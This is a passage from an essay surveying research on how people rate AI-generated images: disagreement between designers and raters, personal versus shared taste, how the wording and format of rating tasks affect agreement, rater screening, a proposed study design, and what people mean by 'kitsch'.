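### Designers who keep disagreeing

Under weak consensus, every pair of designers should agree about equally often, apart from chance variation. Zhu and colleagues report that one designer in each panel stood out. In the style panel, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer on each of the five questions. If that pair were random each time, this would happen to some designer only about 5% of the time, so it is modest evidence of a lasting difference. In the content panel, one designer was in the most-disagreeing pair on three of four questions,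 which is much weaker evidence because it would happen to some designer about 75% of the time by chance.

The style panel's outlier may have had unusual taste or may have been less careful than the others. Giving this designer less weight would improve the data if they were careless, but would remove a real preference if they had unusual taste. The paper suggests either reducing such designers' weight or having them annotate again, but only annotating again would show whether carelessness or taste explains the disagreement.

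Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) are more confident, writing in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* that disagreement in creative fields reflects "genuine differences in taste, not measurement error". They recruited 28 professionals from the same freelance network to judge advertising images, brand images, videos, web pages and apps. These evaluators agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. Their comments often mentioned unreadable text or a confusing layout when they agreed, and they more often explained their choices by personal preference when all the outputs were usable.

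Agreement also changed as a project progressed from early ideas to finished work. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.2 for five random rankings:

| | Early ideas | Mock-up | Refinement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Web pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

By the last stage, all four models were producing acceptable web pages, and the evaluators mostly cited taste as the reason for their preferences. For advertising images, they turned to details they could check, such as lettering, and agreed more.

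We would expect this pattern if taste decides between good designs, but also if good designs are so close that people with identical taste choose between them almost at random. The evaluators' explanations don't show which is true, since someone who barely prefers one page can still find a reason for choosing it. Also, nobody in this study repeated a judgement, and there were only about six prompts for each type of work at each stage.

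### Predicting one designer's choices

Researchers can look for stable taste indirectly, without asking anyone to judge the same pair twice. They can train one program on some of a designer's choices and another on everybody's, then test how well each predicts that designer's choices on new images. Noise can't help either program, because a slip on one pair carries no information about the next. The pooled program should learn shared taste better because it has more examples. If the individual program still predicts the designer better, the designer must have preferences that recur from image to image and that colleagues don't fully share.

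Peng and colleagues ran this test with 20 designers, who each compared the same 600 pairs of phone-app screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the screens as code, so they weren't images from a text-to-image model. The researchers used 360 of each designer's choices for training and 120 others for testing. They further trained UIClip, an existing program for scoring app screens. They gave general-purpose models eight examples similar to the pair being judged, labelled with either that designer's answers or the average of all the designers' answers.

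| Program | One designer's choices | All designers' choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UIClip | 60.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 | 58.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.5% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 56.8% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 56.2% | 54.8% |

The personal version won all five comparisons by small margins. For UIClip, the 2.7-point advantage is 65 more correct answers out of 2,400. All the designers had the same 120 test pairs, made from only 20 screen descriptions, so an advantage of a point or two could depend on which descriptions were in the test. UIClip's advantage also came from training on how strongly designers preferred each screen. When the researchers ignored strength, the personal version scored 57.2%, slightly below the pooled version that used it.

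None of the programs predicted the designers' choices well, so these small differences don't mean that designers have little personal taste. Given the designers' average agreement of 62.4%, a program that always picked the screen most of them preferred could match up to about 75% of individual choices. The pooled UIClip matched only 57.5%, so it missed most of the designers' shared preferences. The personal versions may also have missed most of each designer's personal taste.

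The designers also worked quickly, so much of their disagreement could be noise. They judged 600 pairs in about 90 minutes, or 9 seconds per pair. Peng and colleagues saw some of them change their answers while deciding, and list personal uncertainty as a possible cause of disagreement, though they didn't measure it. Agreement varied by type of screen, from 72% for forms to 54–57% for several others, including login, camera and media-player screens.

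Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 closely divided pairs. Besides colour and density, they disagreed about decoration (large photographs or plain, text-led layouts) and about whether to show one main button or many features. These differences may reflect taste, but the designers saw their old answers before explaining them, which made it easy to justify a choice that had been nearly random. They could also change those answers, and the number of changes would have given a rough measure of consistency, but the paper doesn't report it.

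### Personal taste in generated images

Studies of generated images have found larger gains from modelling each user's taste. *Personalize at Test Time* describes a program that scores each image on 50 visual dimensions, derived from a list of about 500 attributes such as art style, palette and mood. It then estimates how much weight a user gives each dimension. For Pick-a-Pic users with 31 to 60 choices to learn from, personal weights predicted 77.1% of further choices, compared with 69.3% for weights shared by all users.

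An improvement of nearly 8 points is hard to explain as noise, but some of it may not be taste in the usual sense. The users wrote their own prompts, so a program could learn what a person likes to make as well as how they like it to look. The app also reused each winning image in the next comparison. Unless the researchers kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same set, training or test, some test pairs would include an image that the user had already chosen in the training data.

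Maerten and colleagues avoid both problems, because their raters scored images for prompts they hadn't written, and the test images were new to the program. Given 15 ratings from a new person, the program correctly predicted which of two images that person would score higher 66.3% of the time. HPSv3, a reward model that makes the same prediction for every rater, was right 64.3% of the time. HPSv3 was trained on different data, so the 2-point gap may not be due to personalisation.

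Their test on conflicting preferences is more convincing. If Anna scores the left image higher and Ben scores the right one higher, a program that ignores who is rating must be right about one of them and wrong about the other, so its accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50%. The personalised program reached 61.4% for raters whose earlier ratings it had trained on and 55.2% for new raters. Shared taste can't raise accuracy above 50% on these pairs. Neither can differences in how generously people score, because each comparison is between two scores from the same person.

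The program couldn't have reached 100% accuracy, since some conflicts must come from noise. The raters used a slider, so two images they liked equally could still receive slightly different scores. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs with similar scores, the program's accuracy on ordinary pairs rose from about 66% to nearly 80%.

They also tested whether predicting each person's preferences helps produce images that person likes more. They used the program to rewrite prompts for six raters, then had people compare the resulting images without knowing how each was made. Images tailored to the person judging them scored 1,065 Elo points, images tailored to someone else 1,038, and the original images 1,016. The 27-point gap between the first two means that people would choose an image made for them over one made for another rater about 54% of the time. Of the 49 points gained over the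 original images, 22 came from changes that also suited other people.

Knowing a person's past ratings improves predictions more for some subjects than for others. Higashi estimated each person's preferences from 20 ratings and predicted their other ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was higher than with a model that treated everyone alike, by about 0.09 for artworks but only 0.03 for the attractiveness of faces. With 100 ratings, the gain for artworks was 0.12, and it was just as large for works the program had never seen. In a dataset where the same 129 people rated art, fashion and landscapes, raters whose preferences were the opposite of the usual ones in one category did not consistently show this pattern in the others. A designer who often disagrees with colleagues about posters may therefore have ordinary taste in photographs.

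Personal taste needn't be unique to one person. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (2026) describes a program that separates how much people disagree about an image from how far a particular user departs from the average. It combines its model of that user with models of people who have similar taste, and it outperformed earlier programs on four sets of personal ratings. If combining the models helps, groups of people share at least some of the taste that isn't universal.

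Some programs try to put a user's taste into words. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) presents one that infers which criteria matter to a user from a few earlier choices, then scores new images on those criteria. *PreferThinker* (2025) takes a similar approach but relies on invented users with written preference profiles. Success with these users shows that a program can recover a written rule, but it isn't evidence that real people have stable tastes. The paper acknowledges that the profiles may miss the subtlety of real preferences.

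### The same rater six months later

If a program can predict a person's choices on new images, that shows their preference carries over to those images, but not that it lasts. If the person made all their choices in one afternoon, the program may have learned only their mood at the time. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, the representative of a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments rated some of the same generated images again after six months.

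The two sets of ratings had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This statistic counts a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference. Most of the ratings that changed moved by one point on the five-point scale. A program trained on the representative's ratings reached 0.24 when predicting ratings of images from new prompts.

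The researchers examined some of the images whose ratings had changed and concluded that the representative had become more discerning. Several scores fell after the representative apparently noticed mistakes, such as a blindfold on a blind person or a cane where it made no sense. The researchers may be right, but two rounds of ratings can't distinguish a lasting change in standards from ordinary inconsistency. A third round could, because ratings based on new standards should match the second round better than the first.

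This is one person judging how well images represent a community, not how appealing they are. But the representative had spent months working out what good representation meant and still gave noticeably different ratings the second time, so designers who spend 9 seconds on a pair of app screens may well be less consistent.

### Designers and everyone else

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues asked people without design training to judge the same items, so their results can't show whether training makes people agree more. Comparing the designers' tau of 0.15 with the 0.30 for HPD v2's contractors doesn't help, because the images, questions and instructions were all different.

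Two of the studies already described gave the same items to people with different training, but neither tests expertise well. One compared only art history and psychology students. In the other, the HPDv3 team hired only annotators whose answers matched professional artists' answers, so any similarity between the two groups partly reflects the hiring test. The number of candidates who failed, and the pairs they failed on, would reveal more about how professional taste differs from other people's.

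## Experiments that change the rating task

Some researchers have tested how much the task affects ratings by keeping the images fixed and changing only how they ask raters to judge them. Changing the task can affect the average score, the agreement between raters or the ranking of image models, and it may affect one without the others.

### Marking flaws instead of scoring them

In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had six annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning judge 90 images in two ways. The annotators scored each image from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from visual flaws. They also brushed over the faulty regions, and the share of the image they covered became a second score. The researchers called a disagreement extreme if the highest and lowest scores for an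 image differed by at least 40% of the range, which they took to be two points on the 1–5 scale.

| | 1–5 score | Marked area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Margin of error for alpha | 0.27 to 0.50 | 0.56 to 0.89 |
| Images with extreme disagreement | 62.2% | 0% |

The last row makes the improvement look larger than it is, because a two-point gap can easily arise by chance with six raters. Suppose everyone sees an image as a 3, but each rater has a one in four chance of giving it a 2 and a one in four chance of giving it a 4. At least one 2 and one 4 would then appear on 66% of images with six raters, but on only 12.5% with two.

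The 0% also partly reflects how extreme disagreement is defined. With the brush, two annotators disagree extremely only if one marks at least 40% more of the picture than the other. In a later test of four models, the average marked area was at most about 0.5% of the picture, so a gap that large would be very unusual.

The rise in alpha is better evidence, but the two tasks measure slightly different things. A sixth finger can ruin a portrait even though it covers few pixels, and people may not mind a large smudge on a wall. An image can also look unrealistic because of its lighting, even if no single region is flawed.

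Raters also can't mark appeal at one spot in an image, as they can a malformed hand, because qualities such as balanced composition depend on the whole picture. Eldesokey and colleagues kept the 1–5 scale for aesthetic quality and didn't test an alternative, so their experiment gives little reason to expect a similar gain for aesthetic ratings.

Annotators disagreed partly because they didn't know what some subjects or styles looked like. When asked whether an image showed a particular landmark, artistic style or named character, they answered "unsure" 63% of the time. When they saw three reference pictures beside the image, that fell to 2.5%. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, rose from 0.47 to 0.57, though the margins of error overlap.

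### Simple questions and coarse answers

Agreement also depends on what raters judge. Albohn, Martinez and Todorov (2024), in *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, split ratings into shared and private parts, much as Hönekopp did. The shared part was larger for masculinity, which people can read fairly directly from a face, and the private part was larger for trustworthiness. In an earlier study from the same group, *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022), 99 people judged 120 faces. Shared variance was about 60% for masculinity and femininity but under 4% for trustworthiness.

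Some of the variation particular to each rater reflects personal judgement rather than carelessness. *Face evaluation*, a review by Todorov, Oh and colleagues (2025), describes models fitted to one person's judgements of faces. These models predicted how trustworthy that person would find new faces better than models fitted to other people did, but for masculinity it made no difference whose judgements the researchers used. Liking a poster is presumably closer to judging trustworthiness than masculinity, as Specker's results for liking and warmth also suggest.

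A 2023 version of the abstract of *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* also reported that yes/no answers produced more shared variance than scales with several points. The abstract published in 2024 omits this result and lists only the type of judgement and the diversity of the faces. The finding may have failed a later check or not fitted the final paper, so I would treat it as tentative.

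It is easy to see how the effect could arise, though. Suppose Anna and Ben score four images from 1 to 5, and each would answer "yes, I like it" to anything they give at least a 3:

| Image | Anna's score | Ben's score | Anna, yes/no | Ben, yes/no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 3 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 1 | 1 | No | No |

The two raters agree perfectly on the yes/no question, so alpha is 1. On the scale, they order three of the six pairs the same way and three the opposite way, so Kendall's tau is 0. Neither rater's taste changes between the two tasks. The yes/no question would be good enough for a company that wants to throw out bad images like D, but useless for choosing between A and C.

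Giving raters fewer answer options can also lower agreement. If Ben said yes only to a 5, the two would disagree about A and B. This may have happened when six annotators judged lettering in Eldesokey and colleagues' experiment. Their alpha was 0.63 when they were asked whether all the text was correct, 0.81 when they used a 1–5 scale, and 0.89 when they judged each word separately. A yes/no rater has to decide how strict to be about a sign with one wrong letter, whereas a rater using a scale can mark it as nearly right.

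Higher agreement alone therefore does not show that a new task is better. Researchers also have to check that the answers still capture the differences the study needs to measure.

### Four ways to ask about the same images

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, tested whether the task can change which model wins. They collected about 108,000 judgements of how well images matched their prompts, using four methods: an overall score, a judgement of each word in the prompt, a series of yes/no questions generated from the prompt, and a choice between two images. These were the averages for the first three methods on one of their two sets of prompts, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

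| Model | Overall score | Word by word | Yes/no questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was almost level with SDXL on overall scores but clearly last on the yes/no questions. SDXL came first each time, but its lead over Muse was not statistically significant. The methods conflicted less on prompts where raters agreed well, but keeping only those prompts may also make the test easier.

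Even then, ratings from the three single-image methods predicted which image people would pick from a pair only about 70% of the time. Some of the wrong predictions must be noise, but two methods can rank the models identically and still disagree about many individual images.

Alpha was lowest for paired choices, below 0.5 in half of the 12 comparisons between models. Wiles and colleagues conclude that this method seems less reliable. But with the other methods, differences between prompts raise alpha, because raters agree that images fit easy prompts better than hard ones. Paired choices don't get this increase, because both images come from the same prompt.

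One of their examples shows how raters can agree and still give a misleading result. A prompt specified a scene without cars, but the program generated a yes/no question about whether there were cars. Raters would all answer no for a correct image, which would lower its score.

This experiment measured how well images fit the prompt. Rankings by appeal could well depend on the rating method at least as much, because appeal is harder to check than whether an image contains cars, but that is a guess.

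### Clearer labels and more careful raters

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of a questionnaire on 200 images, half photographs and half generated. One used standard five-point labels, and the other described each option more precisely. With the more precise descriptions, agreement between raters (alpha) rose from 0.07 to 0.26 for fit to the caption and from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism.

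The result for realism is harder to interpret because the question changed along with the labels. In the standard version, raters judged general quality, while in the precise version they judged whether the image looked AI-generated or real. The set included 100 photographs, so the second question nearly has a right answer, and the higher agreement doesn't mean that raters agreed more about quality.

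The researchers then kept the precise wording and changed who could take part. All their raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. "Masters" are workers the site has selected for good performance.

| Who could take part | Alpha for realism | Median seconds per task | Realism, generated | Realism, photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers with a good record | 0.11 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
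| The same, in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| The same, after a short test | 0.37 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Masters | 0.53 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

Photographs scored higher than generated images in every group, but the gap grew from 0.97 points among the least selectively recruited workers to 1.93 among the Masters. The least selectively recruited workers apparently gave high scores to nearly everything, so a company that hired them would have concluded that its images were almost as realistic as photographs.

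The pay may have encouraged haste, because everyone earned a flat $0.04 per task. That is $12 an hour at 12 seconds per task but less than $6 at 25 seconds. For the main study, Otani and colleagues raised the fee to $0.05, or about $10 an hour at the median speed.

Training can also raise agreement. In *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that raters recruited by a laboratory came to agree with crowd workers after studying detailed guidelines and examples. The researchers attribute the earlier disagreement mainly to raters misreading the definitions, which is a good reason to train people to spot flickering or impossible movements. But the protocol also treats "video quality" as objective, and defines it partly by aesthetic appeal, including colour, composition and lighting. If the examples teach raters which colours to prefer,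 their agreement is a result of the training and isn't evidence that they share the same taste.

### What the image is for

People may also disagree because they imagine different uses for an image. In *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (2024), Dutta, Chen and colleagues gave nine annotators images for 1,338 prompts. The annotators scored each image from 1 to 4 as a T-shirt graphic, a presentation slide or a phone background. Three people gave one image of a hedgehog 4, 3 and 3 as a T-shirt graphic, and three others gave it 1, 3 and 2 as a phone background.

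Within each use, the researchers compared each person's ratings with the average of the others'. Agreement was 0.45 for T-shirts, 0.44 for presentations and 0.35 for phone backgrounds. (One paragraph of the paper reverses this order, but the tables and the rest of the text support it.) They then compared the average ratings for one use with those for another. Averages contain less noise than one person's ratings, so these figures should be higher than the earlier ones if the use makes no difference. The last column gives my rough estimate of how high, treating the figures as correlations:

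| Uses compared | Agreement | Expected if the use made no difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-shirt and phone background | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Phone background and presentation | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Presentation and T-shirt | 0.46 | 0.63 |

All three are well below the estimate, which suggests that an image people like on a T-shirt isn't always one they want on their phone. But for any given prompt, a different group of three people rated the images for each use, so differences between the groups could also have lowered agreement. This would happen if one group gave lower scores, for example. Having the same people rate the same images for two uses, a week apart, would separate the effect of the use from differences between raters.

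The finding still matters for a question like "which image is better?", which leaves out what the image is for. Some raters may picture a poster and others a thumbnail. Specifying the use could reduce that disagreement without telling raters what to like, unlike Leder's instruction to guess other people's taste.

### Position, order and tiredness

Some effects don't depend on the question raters are asked. For example, some Arena voters prefer the left-hand answer. Suppose one vote in ten goes to the left image whatever it shows. If a company always puts its new model on the left, the model will get 55% of votes against an equally good rival, which looks like a lead of 35 Elo points. Random placement brings this back to 50%, but the votes based on position still shrink a better model's lead, as unusable prompts did on Arena.

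Recording which side each image appears on is also useful. When a pair comes up again with the sides swapped, a rater with a real preference picks the same image, while a rater who favours the left picks the other one.

When raters score images one at a time, a mediocre picture may look better after several bad ones. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), raters scored three images per case for stereotypes, and the researchers shuffled the images and hid which version each one was. Shuffling the questions is less common. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025), 255 people scored 120 drawings each on five scales, always in the same order, with liking first and aesthetics fourth. Someone who gives a drawing a 6 for liking may repeat that score on later scales, and researchers can't tell how often this happens if the order never changes. *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion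 Guidance via Online Feedback* (2025) describes a single question about overall preference "in terms of both aesthetics and prompt adherence", which leaves each rater to decide how to weigh the two.

Researchers set very different limits on how much one person judges:

- For *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), raters took a 30-minute break after at most 30 items.
- In *RAISE* (2025), a study of how real images look, people practised on five images and then worked through two untimed sessions of under half an hour each.
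- In *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024), nine collaborators, friends and relatives of the researchers each filled in forms covering 320 images.

These limits are precautions. None of the three studies varied the length of a session, so they can't show when tiredness begins to change the ratings.

Short viewing times may harm ratings less than one would expect, at least for faces. Todorov and colleagues report that people who see a face for 150 to 200 milliseconds judge its trustworthiness much as they would with unlimited time. A poster with small lettering surely takes longer to judge, and raters who see an image only briefly could miss the mistakes that separate two good models.

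Showing raters the prompt changes what they judge. A rater may find a picture of a cat with elf-like ears charming until they learn that the prompt asked for horns. In *TextCanvasBench* (2026), a test of images containing long passages of text, annotators saw the whole prompt because they needed it to check the text. To measure appeal, a researcher can ask for that rating first, then reveal the prompt and ask separately how well the image fits it.

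### Catching careless raters without removing unusual ones

An attention check is a question with an obvious answer, such as an instruction to click a particular button. It catches people who aren't reading. In *ComfyGI* (2024), 100 people from the recruitment site Prolific compared 42 pairs of images each, for a median of £14.19 an hour, and only one failed the checks. Someone can pass these checks and still judge the images carelessly.

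Repeating items can show whether raters judge consistently. *D-Judge* (2024) reports adding duplicate images to its questionnaire for this purpose. In *ScoreDial* (2026), raters compared two methods for making a tyre look more slip-resistant or soap more translucent. Eight comparisons appeared twice, and the researchers excluded anyone who picked the same method both times in three or fewer of the eight. They set this rule before analysing the data, so they couldn't choose exclusions to suit their results. The rule also doesn't exclude anyone for disagreeing with the majority.

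This check is lenient, because someone who guessed would pass it 64% of the time unless a separate rule against giving the same answer on every screen excluded them. Requiring at least seven matches out of eight would let through only 4% of guessers, but it would exclude half of the people who repeat their choices 80% of the time. Requiring at least 14 matches out of 20 would let through 6% of guessers and 91% of these more consistent people.

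When the question is about taste, a careful rater who likes two posters equally may well choose differently when shown them again. Excluding that person would make raters look more decisive than they are.

### Whether reporting has improved

Otani and colleagues also surveyed 37 text-to-image papers, mostly from conferences between 2017 and 2022. Twenty used human raters. Of those, 18 reported the number of images or other samples, 11 the number of raters, four the number of ratings per sample and three the pay. None reported how much raters agreed. One explanation, from *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision* (2022), is that reviewers expect a user study but rarely examine whether its results are meaningful.

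There seems to be no later count of the same details in image papers. The survey of video generation by Zhang and colleagues, published a year later, covers 89 papers. Of these, 44 relied entirely on automatic measures, two used agreement between raters as a quality check, nine described the rating interface and none shared its code. *SPHERE* (2025) reported that only five of 39 papers on systems for people and AI working together had tested more than 30 participants. In October 2026, *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) still described inconsistent methods as a problem, although it relied on the 2024 survey for this.

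Papers from late 2026 vary in how well they collect and report ratings. *TextCanvasBench* reports alpha separately for each quality its annotators scored, and its margins of error account for the choice of prompts. The raters for *IMPLICIT-Bench* were 12 unpaid students from the researchers' own group, but the paper at least discloses this, which most papers in the 2023 survey would not have done.

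### A study design

Suppose a team wants to know how much of the disagreement about generated images comes from stable taste. It could recruit 60 people and choose 40 images without obvious flaws: ten portraits, ten landscapes, ten posters and ten abstract designs. The choice of images affects the result, as it did with Hönekopp's faces, so the team should pick them without looking at any ratings. It would also group the images into 20 pairs of the same kind.

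Each rater would complete the same tasks three times, a week apart. In each session they would first look through all the images quickly, then score each one and choose one from each pair. The study would produce 7,200 scores and 3,600 choices. At 12 minutes a session, it would take 36 hours of raters' time and cost about £510 at the rate paid in *ComfyGI*, plus the recruitment site's fees.

For single images, the question would be "How much would you like to have this picture on your wall?", answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much) with a label on every point. For pairs, it would be "Which would you rather have on your wall?", with the options left, right and no preference. Both questions name the same use, and neither mentions quality or the prompt, which raters wouldn't see. The team can later convert the seven-point scores into yes/no answers to see how much agreement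 rises, but it couldn't recover seven-point scores from yes/no answers.

Software would shuffle the images for every person and session. Half the people would score single images first, and the other half would start with the pairs. The images in each pair would swap sides in the second session and appear in random positions in the third.

**Exclusions.** Each session would include two attention checks. The team would publish an exclusion rule before collecting data, such as excluding anyone who fails three of the six checks, and would report the results with and without those people. It wouldn't exclude anyone for changing their mind, since that is what the study measures.

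To test a change in wording, the team could recruit 120 people and give a randomly chosen half of them the reworded question. Ranking image models requires many more prompts and fewer repeats. Otani and colleagues needed more than 100 prompts to rank four quite unequal models consistently, and they recommend more than 500.

The team should publish the images, prompts, model versions, exact questions, screenshots, pay and median time. Above all, it should publish every original answer with an anonymous number for each rater, because summaries can hide what happened to the answers. In *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), for example, items whose three scores differed by two points or more received three extra ratings, which the paper says reduced disagreement. Extra scores can't shrink the gap between the highest and lowest, so the researchers must have either measured disagreement differently or replaced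 some scores, and the original answers would show which.

Here are four made-up records for one pair of posters, A and B:

| Rater | Session | Image on the left | Choice | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 1 | A | A | 6.2 |
| 17 | 2 | B | A | 5.1 |
| 23 | 1 | A | A | 1.4 |
| 23 | 2 | B | B | 1.2 |

Rater 17 chose A whether it was on the left or the right of the screen, while rater 23 chose whatever was on the left, in under a second and a half. A summary would include only the total, three votes to one for A.

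## What people mean by "kitsch", "slop" and "cringe"

Most of the raters in these studies said how much they liked an image or which of two they preferred. Critics of AI-generated images often call them kitsch, slop or cringe instead. People can like an image they consider tacky, so these words don't simply mark the low end of a liking scale. For example, someone can enjoy a picture of two kittens asleep in a teacup, know that it is tacky, and hang it in the kitchen. On a single scale from "tacky" to "beautiful", that person might give the kittens a 4 out of 7 and give the same score to a dull photograph of a car park.

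People can distinguish how much they like something from their other judgments of it when researchers ask about each separately. In *Subjective Ratings of Beauty and Aesthetics*, participants rated oil paintings for artistic value and for how much they liked them. Classicist paintings received the highest ratings for artistic value, while impressionist paintings were liked most. The instructions told participants that the two ratings should reflect different things, which may have widened the difference between them.

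Whether viewers call an image art is still related to how much they like it. *But Is It really Art?* asked viewers whether each image was art and how much they liked it out of 100. Liking averaged 35.5 when viewers called an image art and 14.6 when they didn't. Yet the images the researchers had picked as "Kitsch/Bad" scored about 25 to 30, the same range as abstract art and well above photographs of everyday objects (16.5).

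### Ten pairs of short stories

The clearest evidence that raters mean different things by "kitsch" comes from a study of short stories. For *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a fiction competition. GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, summarised each one in under 20 words and wrote a new story from the summary alone. In a pilot study, 60 people read some of the pairs of original and generated stories without knowing where the stories came from. They chose the kitschier story in each pair and wrote what they meant by "kitsch".

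Of the 485 votes, 50.7% named the AI story, which is close to chance. Klinge and colleagues then grouped the participants by their definitions and found that the groups had voted in opposite directions. For the main study, they showed 101 new people four definitions and asked each person to pick one and apply it to every pair. Of the 505 votes in that study, 59.5% named the AI story.

| What "kitsch" meant to the rater | Pilot: people | Pilot: AI story kitschier | Main study: people | Main study: AI story kitschier |
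| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotionally charged | 20 | 68.2% | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to take in | 4 | 70.0% | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 19 | 31.0% | 22 | 31.8% |
| Niche or ironic taste | 12 | 38.9% | 27 | 42.2% |
| Unclear | 5 | 60.0% | – | – |
| Everyone | 60 | 50.7% | 101 | 59.5% |

The overall percentage therefore depends heavily on who takes part. If everyone on the panel thought kitsch meant emotionally charged, they would have named the AI story about 85% of the time. If everyone thought it meant bad art, they would have named it about 32% of the time. The mixed panel would have scored low on an ordinary measure of agreement, and a researcher could easily have blamed carelessness or taste.

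Participants in the main study also said which story they had enjoyed more, and 67% of their votes went to the AI story. That share was similar in all four groups (roughly 60% to 72%). The groups differed in how enjoyment went together with kitsch. The last column below combines the paper's estimates with the shares in the table above:

| What "kitsch" meant | Enjoyed the AI story more, if they found it kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more, if they found the human one kitschier | Enjoyed whichever story they found kitschier |
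| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotionally charged | 63.8% | 50.0% | 62% |
| Easy to take in | 80.0% | 52.0% | 71% |
| Bad art | 28.6% | 90.7% | 15% |
| Niche or ironic taste | 71.9% | 64.1% | 51% |

The 22 people who took kitsch to mean bad art used the word much as they would use a low rating on a liking scale, but the 52 people in the first two groups usually preferred the story they had just called kitschier.

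Klinge and colleagues suggest that people may like the AI stories *because* they are kitschy. The experiment can't establish that, partly because the definitions of kitsch mentioned enjoyment. The "easy to take in" definition described a kitschy story as skilfully written and pleasant to read, while the "bad art" definition suggested that it might not be fun to read. Raters who followed these definitions would have produced some of the pattern in the table regardless of what they thought of the stories.

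The summaries may also have made the AI stories more sentimental. One competition story follows a man drinking on a park bench near a playground. GPT-4o's summary mentioned "heartbreaking guilt and despair" and left out the bench. The AI story based on that summary has a father clutching his dead daughter's stuffed lion and resolving to honour her memory. Human writers given the same summary might be just as sentimental. Hiring a few to try would show how much of the difference comes from the AI.

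These were English stories, and a single model wrote all the AI versions. Nobody appears to have repeated the design with images. In the nearest study, *Machine kitsch theory*, Wiradarmo and Azhar (2025) surveyed 553 people in Indonesian cities about three AI-generated pictures. They discuss the results in terms of kitsch, but asked people how interested they were in the pictures, not how kitschy the pictures seemed. Klinge and colleagues expect their argument to hold for image models trained towards mass appeal, which is plausible but untested.

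### What makes a picture kitsch

Two of the four definitions come from the philosophy of art. The philosopher Kulka, in *Kitsch and Art* (1996), gives three conditions that a picture has to meet to count as kitsch:

- Its subject is emotionally charged.
- Viewers can identify the subject instantly and without effort.
- It doesn't substantially enrich what viewers already associate with the subject.

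*A Functional Model of Kitsch and Art* (Ortlieb and Carbon, 2019) illustrates these conditions with three pictures of couples. *First Kiss*, which shows two small children with large heads and round cheeks, meets all of them. Picasso's *The Kiss* (1928) has an equally emotional subject, but the couple look like a pile of stone slabs, so few viewers would recognise them at once. The couple in Magritte's *The Lovers* (also 1928) are easy to recognise, but cloth covers their faces and viewers start wondering why.

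Kulka thought a picture could meet the conditions to a greater or lesser degree. Ortlieb and Carbon (2018), in *Kitsch and Perception*, turned this into a formula, with each quantity running from 0 to 1:

kitschiness = positive emotion of the subject × identifiability × conventionality

With made-up values, *First Kiss* might get 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 and *The Lovers* 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.16. Averaging the three values would put them much closer, at 0.90 and 0.67. Multiplying fits Kulka's view that every condition is necessary, because one low value makes the whole product low. Ortlieb and Carbon propose ways to measure each part, such as how quickly people can name the subject, but the paper doesn't include a test of the formula. Ratings of a few dozen pictures would show whether multiplying predicts "kitschy" ratings better than averaging.

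Even these specialists disagree about what counts as kitsch. Ortlieb and Carbon restrict it to positive emotions, whereas Kulka's examples include children in tears. The grieving father with the stuffed lion would be kitsch under Kulka's definition but probably not under Ortlieb and Carbon's. Klinge and colleagues showed their participants a compromise definition, which allows sadness if it is caused by love.

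Kitsch also depends on what the viewer has seen before. A garden gnome may be a novelty to a child, and Klimt's *The Kiss* was daring in 1908 but is now printed on coffee mugs. The same pictures in an image generator's default style could seem fresh at launch and tacky a year later, so ratings of kitschiness need to include the date they were collected.

Ratings can also depend on whether the question treats kitsch as a category or a quality. Schmalzried argues in *The Antinomy of Kitsch* that kitsch and art are mutually exclusive categories, although a work of art can still be kitschy. A rater who agrees could answer "How kitschy is this?" for a Klimt painting, but could not describe it as kitschy art if the only options were "art" and "kitsch".

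### Why easy images please

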